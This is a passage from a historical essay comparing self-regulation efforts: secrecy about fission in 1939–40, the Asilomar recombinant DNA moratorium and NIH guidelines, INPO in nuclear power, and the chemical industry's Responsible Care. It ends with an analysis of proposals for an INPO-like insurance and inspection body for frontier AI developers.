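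*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's wartime history of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that appeared in Physical Review before all the Americans had joined. Weart gives a fuller account and thinks the scheme nearly succeeded. He may overstate how close it came, since Joliot still refused after Szilard had corrected the error, and his other reasons had not changed.

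George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist whom Szilard and Fermi had asked to settle their dispute, now decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia's papers were published. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and George Thomson in Britain decided to warn his government. The French paper thus helped start official nuclear research in Britain and in Germany, where Szilard had wanted to prevent it.

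### A committee at the journals

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists kept publishing. Szilard hoped that a new federal committee on uranium would impose secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who gave up publishing, since they had not yet established their reputations and would sacrifice more than senior physicists. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

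Szilard had already begun persuading people, one at a time, to withhold their work. He withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor would work, and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, held back his thesis. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so they cause more fissions. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed after Pegram asked too. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

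This method worked only on physicists whom Szilard could reach and who knew their work was dangerous. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more systematic way to withhold papers. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, and he persuaded it to set up a committee on publications. He then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A panel of physicists read each paper and told the editor whether to publish it. Breit offered physicists whose papers were withheld eventual publication, with the original dates and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told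 Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

Within weeks, the committee controlled what American journals published on fission. Smyth emphasizes that the arrangement was purely voluntary. Physical Review honored Breit's promise to the authors. According to APS News (2024), it printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

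Breit needed a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory in several countries. But by then German troops were also overrunning France, which weakened the principled objections and removed the rival whose refusal had broken the first agreement. Breit's success therefore doesn't prove that his method would have worked in peacetime.

### What the silence hid and what it gave away

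Keeping the Columbia figure for carbon secret may have mattered most. German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The missing papers were also a clue for anyone who knew what should have appeared. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Public announcements gave even non-experts a hint that something was being withheld. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and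 that Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

The influence of Flerov's letter is uncertain. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 but that nobody acted on it at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb in September 1942. Open publication had also helped Soviet physicists. Two of them used a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

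### The Berg letter

TIME's *DOOMSDAY* described the biologists' 1974 appeal as the first such attempt at self-policing since 1939. The appeal grew out of a single canceled experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, feared that genes linked to tumors might get into E. coli, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. He called Berg, who could not be certain the work was safe and put it aside.

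By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco had inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into E. coli. When Cohen described this work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, the participants held an extra session on its risks. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, then wrote to the national academies of science and medicine. According to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, they warned that hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". They also published their letter in *Science*, which spread the concern well beyond the conference.

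The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee. Its appeal, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have.
- Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

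The committee asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. It called on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its members acknowledged that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks and asking colleagues to postpone worthwhile work.

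Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed this voluntary moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the American national bioethics commission, says only that there were no known violations. A laboratory could have done a forbidden experiment without being noticed if it waited to publish.

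The Berg letter avoided several weaknesses of Szilard's appeal. The French had known of only two refugees behind Szilard's plan, whereas the letter's 11 signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had pioneered the technique and were well placed to race ahead with it. The letter appeared in both Science and Nature, so each laboratory knew that its rivals had seen it too. It also specified which experiments to defer. A meeting early in 1975 would reconsider the deferral, so researchers who complied could expect to lose months rather than years.

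### Asilomar and a common scale of risk

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, who had promised not to file stories until the meeting ended. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the experiments to resume without restrictions. He shouted that the group could not even measure the risks. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that participants eventually accepted rules because they feared that the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most research should resume under strict precautions and that some experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available. The new NIH committee adopted their draft as interim rules the day the meeting ended.

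NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of permitted experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4), meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), meant to prevent any that escaped from surviving or doing harm.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| **P1** | Standard microbiological practice |
| **P2** | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
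| **P3** | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
| **P4** | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out |
| **EK1** | The standard laboratory strain of E. coli, which is unlikely to colonize the human bowel |
| **EK2** | An altered strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| **EK3** | An EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals |

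The scale in the guidelines set the same requirements for rival laboratories trying to clone the same gene. If NIH had told researchers only to take reasonable care, a cautious laboratory would have had to guess what its rivals considered reasonable and might have lost a race to a less cautious one. Many of these requirements were easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a laboratory has an airlock. Researchers could also do most of the riskier experiments, rather than give them up, if they built a better laboratory or used a weaker strain.

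But the rules delayed some laboratories more than others. A laboratory that already had the right ventilation could start at once, while others had to rebuild. Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School never got his laboratory certified at the second-highest level of physical containment because its ventilation was inadequate.

The guidelines also contained a procedure for changing them. As researchers gained experience and found that the dangers were small, NIH could relax the rules without abandoning them.

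### Grants, breaches and companies

NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. The guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but other federal agencies then agreed to require them for the work they funded. A scientist who ignored the rules could lose the means to do any research, a far greater loss than a delay to one experiment.

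The best-known breach happened in a race to clone the gene for insulin. In January 1977, the NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322, a loop of DNA for carrying genes into bacteria, but nobody was allowed to use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used it before then to clone the rat insulin gene, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it for the growth hormone gene. Cook-Deegan judges that they first broke the rule by mistake, because they heard of the approval by telephone and did not realize that certification was a separate step. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that pBR322 was not certified, but he did not destroy the bacteria until March 19, more than two weeks after confirming that he had the gene. He then repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and less safe. In May, the laboratory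 heads announced that they had cloned the first mammalian gene, without mentioning the breach.

A reporter for Science revealed it in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the group had finished so fast when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. Rivals are well placed to ask such questions because they know how long the work takes under the rules.

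The penalties were uneven. Investigations at UCSF and NIH led to no further action, although a federal judge in a later patent case uncovered facts that the investigators had missed. Thomas, who openly called the dangers imaginary but followed the rules, had his grants for this work frozen for five months over a missing document. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, received the heaviest penalty. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, deliberately breaking both the DNA guidelines and the more important rules on human experiments. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to many of his applications for research funding.

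Companies were outside this system because NIH had no grants to take away from them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research from 1977 onwards, some of which would have covered industry, but none became law. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines anyway, and many companies voluntarily sent NIH details of their work for approval. He argues that researchers in general complied at first because they feared the hazards, and later because they understood that a breach could make the public distrust the whole field. The pending bills probably helped too, since a scandal at one company could have led Congress to regulate them all. The evidence about companies is weaker than the evidence about universities because it depends largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

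The danger came to seem more speculative as the rewards grew, and Cook-Deegan also thinks there would have been more breaches if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect.

### Who could defect and who controlled a bottleneck

In 1939, any one of several laboratories could defeat the effort to withhold fission results by publishing its own, because a published result was available in every country and could not be taken back. Once Joliot had published, Columbia gained little by staying silent. In 1974, by contrast, if one biologist had done a forbidden experiment, others would still have reduced the risk by putting off theirs, although a single escaped organism could have endangered everyone. A biologist who went ahead could not count on a lasting lead either, and Ullrich had to destroy his bacteria and clone the gene again.

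In 1939, Szilard's group might have been able to block the decisive French paper through Nature, the British journal to which the French sent it. The organizers had expected Nature to cooperate, but it printed the paper. A refusal would probably have gained only a little time, since Joliot could have turned to a French journal. By June 1940, nearly all the physicists whose work concerned Breit were sending their papers to American journals, so a committee advising those journals could stop almost all of the papers, though not those of Peierls, who published in Britain.

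NIH had a stronger position than Breit's committee because a funder can prevent an experiment, while a journal can only keep its result from rivals. Scientists did much of the judging in both systems, which made the decisions easier for other scientists to accept. Breit's committee and NIH had to win over only those potential defectors who needed journal publication or NIH funding.

### What Asilomar left out

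Critics have long objected that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made a similar complaint in 1975 (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). Apart from the lawyers and journalists, nearly all the participants were researchers, and many wanted to use the technique themselves.

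The Asilomar meeting also left out money. A few weeks beforehand, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and UCSF had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. The meeting also left out biological weapons, which a recent treaty had supposedly dealt with. The Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons program that involved members of its Asilomar delegation.

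Defenders of the meeting can reply that it succeeded because its aim was narrow enough to settle by a vote. The public also had a say afterwards, through hearings in Congress and a fierce debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council temporarily halted the research. The NIH committee eventually opened its meetings and included experts in law, ethics and consumer advocacy. But by then scientists had decided that the question was how to do the work safely, which made it harder for others to ask whether to do it at all.

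Some scientists thought even this was too cautious. According to Distillations magazine, Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Berg believed the early caution had helped the technology succeed later. The experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and the pause was short. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competitors can stop for some months while they write rules, but much weaker evidence that they would give up something valuable for good.

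### The fiftieth anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organizers invited social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, and included participants from China and the Global South, who had been absent in 1975. Even so, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) carried an open statement that challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves.

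The agenda was so broad that the participants could not agree on a single outcome. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about 30 people. One session spent hours on how to measure the environmental risks of releasing modified organisms. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told it did not. The participants barely discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organizers had proposed the subject. Cobb, who attended, regards the entreaties as beginnings rather than conclusions.

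Some of the most detailed appeals concerned mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things generally use only one. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which may offer new ways to fight infection. A mirror bacterium would be a whole organism built from them. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals or plants that have no defense against it. In 2024, dozens of leading researchers published an appeal against creating one.

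They made this appeal before anyone had built a mirror bacterium, and before companies had products or investors that depended on it. Cobb thinks this is the right time, and gives AI as an example of a technology whose critics face large financial interests and can now do little to restrict it. Holding back is also easier for researchers who have not yet built careers on the work. However, the Berg letter asked for a pause only until a meeting a few months away, while an appeal never to build something has to persuade future researchers too. The appeals on mirror life are implicitly addressed to leading scientists, governments and funding agencies. The agencies could refuse grants for the work, as NIH could in the 1970s, but that will be enough only as long as nobody can build a mirror bacterium without those grants.

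## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals after disasters

The biologists at Asilomar agreed on rules before their experiments had hurt anyone. American nuclear utilities and chemical makers each organized only after an accident at one company had turned the public against the whole industry. The utilities created an institute that inspects every plant and can get a badly run one into serious trouble. The chemical makers wrote detailed codes but, for more than a decade, let each company report on its own compliance.

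In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The founding chairman of the utilities' new institute later drew the lesson that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes him and treats an industry's reputation as a kind of commons, a shared resource that a few careless firms can ruin for the rest.

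The chemical industry had a far deadlier accident in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

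When companies share a reputation, each has a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful. Each has a weaker reason to be careful itself, because its rivals bear part of the harm from its accidents.

### How INPO inspects its members

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit now based in Atlanta. Executives of the member utilities fill its board, and a council made up mainly of people from outside the nuclear industry advises them, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

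Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO then posted useful lessons on a private website for its members. The visiting engineers could also use what they had seen to improve their own plants.

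Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Utilities accept this partly because INPO keeps its findings within the industry. Each year, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to face peers who know the business and whose own companies would suffer if his plant had an accident.

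Insurance also gives utilities a reason to stay in INPO. A utility must be a member of INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. NEIL writes essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). The law doesn't require utilities to join INPO, but one that left would probably struggle to insure its plant.

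The owner of Three Mile Island already had liability coverage from another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, when the accident happened, so insurance alone had not been enough to prevent it. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers handle risks shared by a whole industry better than ordinary insurers do. One accident is weak evidence for that, especially since nobody knows how many accidents the older insurer had prevented.

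The NRC backs up INPO with its power to revoke a plant's license. INPO usually relies on persuasion, but King and Lenox report that it has twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Trout describes how INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO could not close a plant itself, but a utility that ignored its advice had reason to fear that INPO would tell the NRC.

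### How much of the safety record belongs to INPO

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes appalling safety practices at American reactors before Three Mile Island and gives INPO much of the credit for making them safer afterwards. Rees conducted well over one hundred interviews for the book. Interviews are a good way to learn how peer pressure works, but people who took part in a reform may overrate what it achieved.

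The most quoted safety figure is the number of nuclear accidents in the United States since 1979, which Camacho puts at zero. About 100 reactors have been running for most of that time, a total of more than 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of no serious accident in 4,000 reactor-years would be only about 2 percent. At 1 in 4,000 it would be 37 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 67 percent. The record makes a very high accident rate unlikely, but it cannot show whether reactors are fairly safe or extremely safe.

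Emergency shutdowns happen more often, so they are easier to study. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effect on American reactors and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so much of INPO's advice may have paid for itself.

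INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's because both changed at the same time. Three Mile Island also led to more federal rules and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. There is also no comparison group. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every company in an industry joins a program at the same time, researchers have difficulty identifying its effect. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own trade association, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement not only to INPO but also to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and a shift towards rules based on measured risk.

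It may not be possible to separate INPO's contribution to safety from the NRC's. INPO's advice carries weight partly because the NRC can punish a utility that ignores it, and the NRC learns things from INPO that its own inspectors might miss. This matters in 2026 because Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer NRC inspections. If the NRC became much weaker, INPO might lose some of its influence too.

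### Responsible Care and its codes

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, and the American chemical industry adopted its own version in 1989. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, required all of its roughly 180 members to take part. Trade associations rarely impose such duties, since a company can often benefit from their lobbying without joining. Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that environmental codes have appeared only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

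Companies adopted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes dealt with emergency response, pollution, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the safety of products after sale. They prescribed practices but did not set targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper.

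Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it never did. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on meetings where leading companies could put pressure on those that had fallen behind.

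| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Every American utility with a nuclear plant | About 180 companies, including most of the largest |
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | The company itself, with an optional peer review from 1996 |
| **Who learns the result** | The chief executives of the other utilities | The trade association |
| **What a poor performer risks** | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, a report to the NRC | Pressure from other members, and an expulsion that never came |

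### Whether members polluted less

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care left many companies outside, so researchers could compare members with non-members. They also had good data, because American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987.

King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Members made up about a tenth of the companies but owned roughly a third of the plants.

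The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have done the most good unintentionally, by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them appear to pollute more. The results give no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but they are weaker evidence that the program increased it.

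Companies may have joined because of how much they expected to pollute, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow then has less work left to do to meet the program's requirements, and if it joins, all its plants become members. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute more than similar plants outside the program, membership is a likely cause.

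In an early draft of the study, some versions of the analysis showed a 7 to 9 percent increase in the intensity of toxic air pollution, and others showed no clear effect. The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership canceled out between three and four years of progress. The method fails if a company that learns to clean up one plant uses the knowledge at its others, because the pressure in New Jersey would then directly affect pollution at plants in Louisiana. The study includes statistical tests for this problem, but these cannot rule it out.

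The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of about 15 percent from the same starting point. The program probably prevented some accidents, but the estimates differ too much to say with much confidence how many.

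These findings fit together if companies joined mainly to protect their reputation. An explosion makes the news and reminds people of Bhopal, while a chimney that emits slightly more than it should attracts little attention. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to its rivals after Responsible Care began than it had just after Bhopal. The industry therefore got at least some of the protection it wanted, whether or not its members polluted less. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen. Unlike fishermen, who cannot restore a fishery by improving its image, a trade association can help its members by changing what people think of them.

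Utilities also protected their reputation by keeping damaging information quiet. After the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactor, embarrassing evidence about both companies started to come out. Trout reports that the companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who wanted no more bad publicity.

### Why weak programs attract poor performers

King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their size and type of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Economists call this adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people or companies that the party making it least wants. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding and members making less effort after they join.

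A program that doesn't check its members can benefit dirty companies at the expense of clean ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clean company's reputation is worth 8 to it, a dirty company's is worth 2, and the dirty company would have to spend 4 to become clean. If both join the program, they carry the same label, so the public judges each by the average, which is worth 5. The dirty company gains 3 without spending anything, and the clean one loses 3. If the clean company then leaves, the public soon takes the label as a sign that a company is dirty.

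Now suppose the program admits only companies that pass a reliable inspection. The dirty company has to spend 4 to get in, but it then has a reputation worth 8, leaving it with 4 instead of 2. It cleans up and joins, and the clean company keeps its 8.

Poor performers had other reasons to join Responsible Care. The program was meant to help members learn from the leaders, and poor performers had more to learn. They were also more likely to face lawsuits, and membership could help them argue that they had followed accepted practice. But King and Lenox found no evidence that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. Larger and better-known companies, and those that made mostly chemicals, were also more likely to belong. They may have had too much at stake in the industry's reputation to leave, even though the program let others hide behind them.

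### What outside certification changed

The association eventually accepted that self-reporting was not enough. In 1996 it added a voluntary review by other companies, and in 2002 it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. The audits started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete them. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the program.

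Two studies found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents at members' plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

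Much of this is probably due to what the auditors had to check. According to an earlier draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), a company had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. An INPO team, by contrast, spends two weeks watching people run the plant.

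The certificates also came late. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 percent in 1988, so members may have already done most of what the program could require. The two studies therefore show that adding auditors to this program in 2005 achieved little, but auditors with tougher standards in 1990 might have achieved more.

### Utilities that did not compete for customers

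King and Lenox mention three differences that could explain why INPO worked better than Responsible Care. INPO involved fewer companies, the NRC could punish those that ignored the rules, and regulation limited competition between utilities. The lack of similar limits on competition is the biggest obstacle to copying INPO in AI.

When the utilities founded INPO, most of them were regional monopolies whose customers could not switch to another company, and state regulators generally set prices that covered approved costs. A utility therefore lost nothing by explaining to another how to prevent a pump failure. In the two-firm example, a firm that races alone gains 2 because it gets ahead of its rival. If neither firm can take the other's customers, most of this gain disappears, and even mild disapproval from fellow executives may keep both careful.

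AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers. A lesson about training a model safely may also help a rival train a better one, so sharing it could put a developer at a disadvantage. An executive whose company comes last in a private safety ranking might be embarrassed, but the company could still be leading the market.

The nuclear industry now offers a small test of how much competition affects self-regulation. Every utility with a nuclear plant is still a member of INPO, even though some states later opened their electricity markets to competition, but INPO's inspections were well established by then. The new reactor companies are a harder test. Many come from Silicon Valley, and they are racing to get their first reactors running. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers.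 An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. A former NRC official said newcomers have not seen INPO's benefits and tend to see it as more red tape. Place says INPO is already working or talking with most of the leading new companies, and insurers' use of its standards may bring in others. Even so, the new companies, which resemble AI developers more closely than the old utilities do, have been slower to join.

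### Proposals to copy INPO for AI

According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who look to nuclear safety regulation are quite optimistic that AI regulators can build on it. Trout has one of the most detailed plans for something like INPO for AI. He has a professional interest in the idea because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products, although he says the company did not fund his article.

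Trout would have the government require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude. A developer could not legally meet this requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Because there would be only a few customers, he expects the best outcome to be a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL. It would inspect developers, set conditions for coverage and charge careless developers more. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit too. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of government action, and suggests that policymakers could emphasize the same factors in AI.

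Trout thinks AI developers need a body like INPO for two reasons. First, like utilities, they would all suffer from a disaster at one company, so each has a reason to let the others pay for safety. Second, they could cause a disaster even with good intentions. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. Sharing information before release could reduce this danger even if the companies trusted each other completely. Trout considers the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the beginnings of a suitable body, but thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

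Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Critics of regulation by insurance, whose work Trout discusses, also give examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. A mutual with no competitors would have less reason to undercharge. But no premium can reflect losses beyond the most the insurer would have to pay, and these are the losses that worry people most about AI.

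Others have already tried to copy INPO in a competitive industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chair of the presidential commission investigating it wanted a similar body for offshore drilling, with strong government backing, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* called the idea intriguing but said that the industry had too many different companies and methods, that joint action raised antitrust concerns, and that companies would worry about exposing their secrets. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so the number of companies should be less of a problem, but antitrust law and trade secrets are at least as serious for AI as for oil. Trout hopes that a government mandate would protect cooperation on safety from antitrust challenges.

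An AI version of INPO would also need the backing of a regulator whose reactions developers could predict. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Developers therefore have reason to fear a blocked release, but an industry body cannot easily tell them how to avoid one. ARI wants the federal government to hold every developer's published safety policy to minimum standards. Inspectors could then warn a company that it was about to fall short, much as INPO can warn a utility.

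Inspectors of AI companies would have to know what to look for. INPO could hire people who had run reactors for years and recognized a well-run one, but AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a powerful model is safe. Inspectors may instead check whether a company has the right committees and documents, as Responsible Care's auditors did. The outside auditors that companies have promised to hire under the 2026 White House Accord could end up doing the same.

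Even a close copy of INPO might not slow the race. INPO seldom had to ask utilities to give up output, since its advice usually helped reactors run longer without interruption. A similar body could probably persuade AI developers to fix security flaws or share accident reports, because these measures also protect their business. But a developer that delays a more capable model could lose its lead, which is a much larger penalty than a low place in a private ranking.

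## DNA synthesis firms that agreed to screen orders

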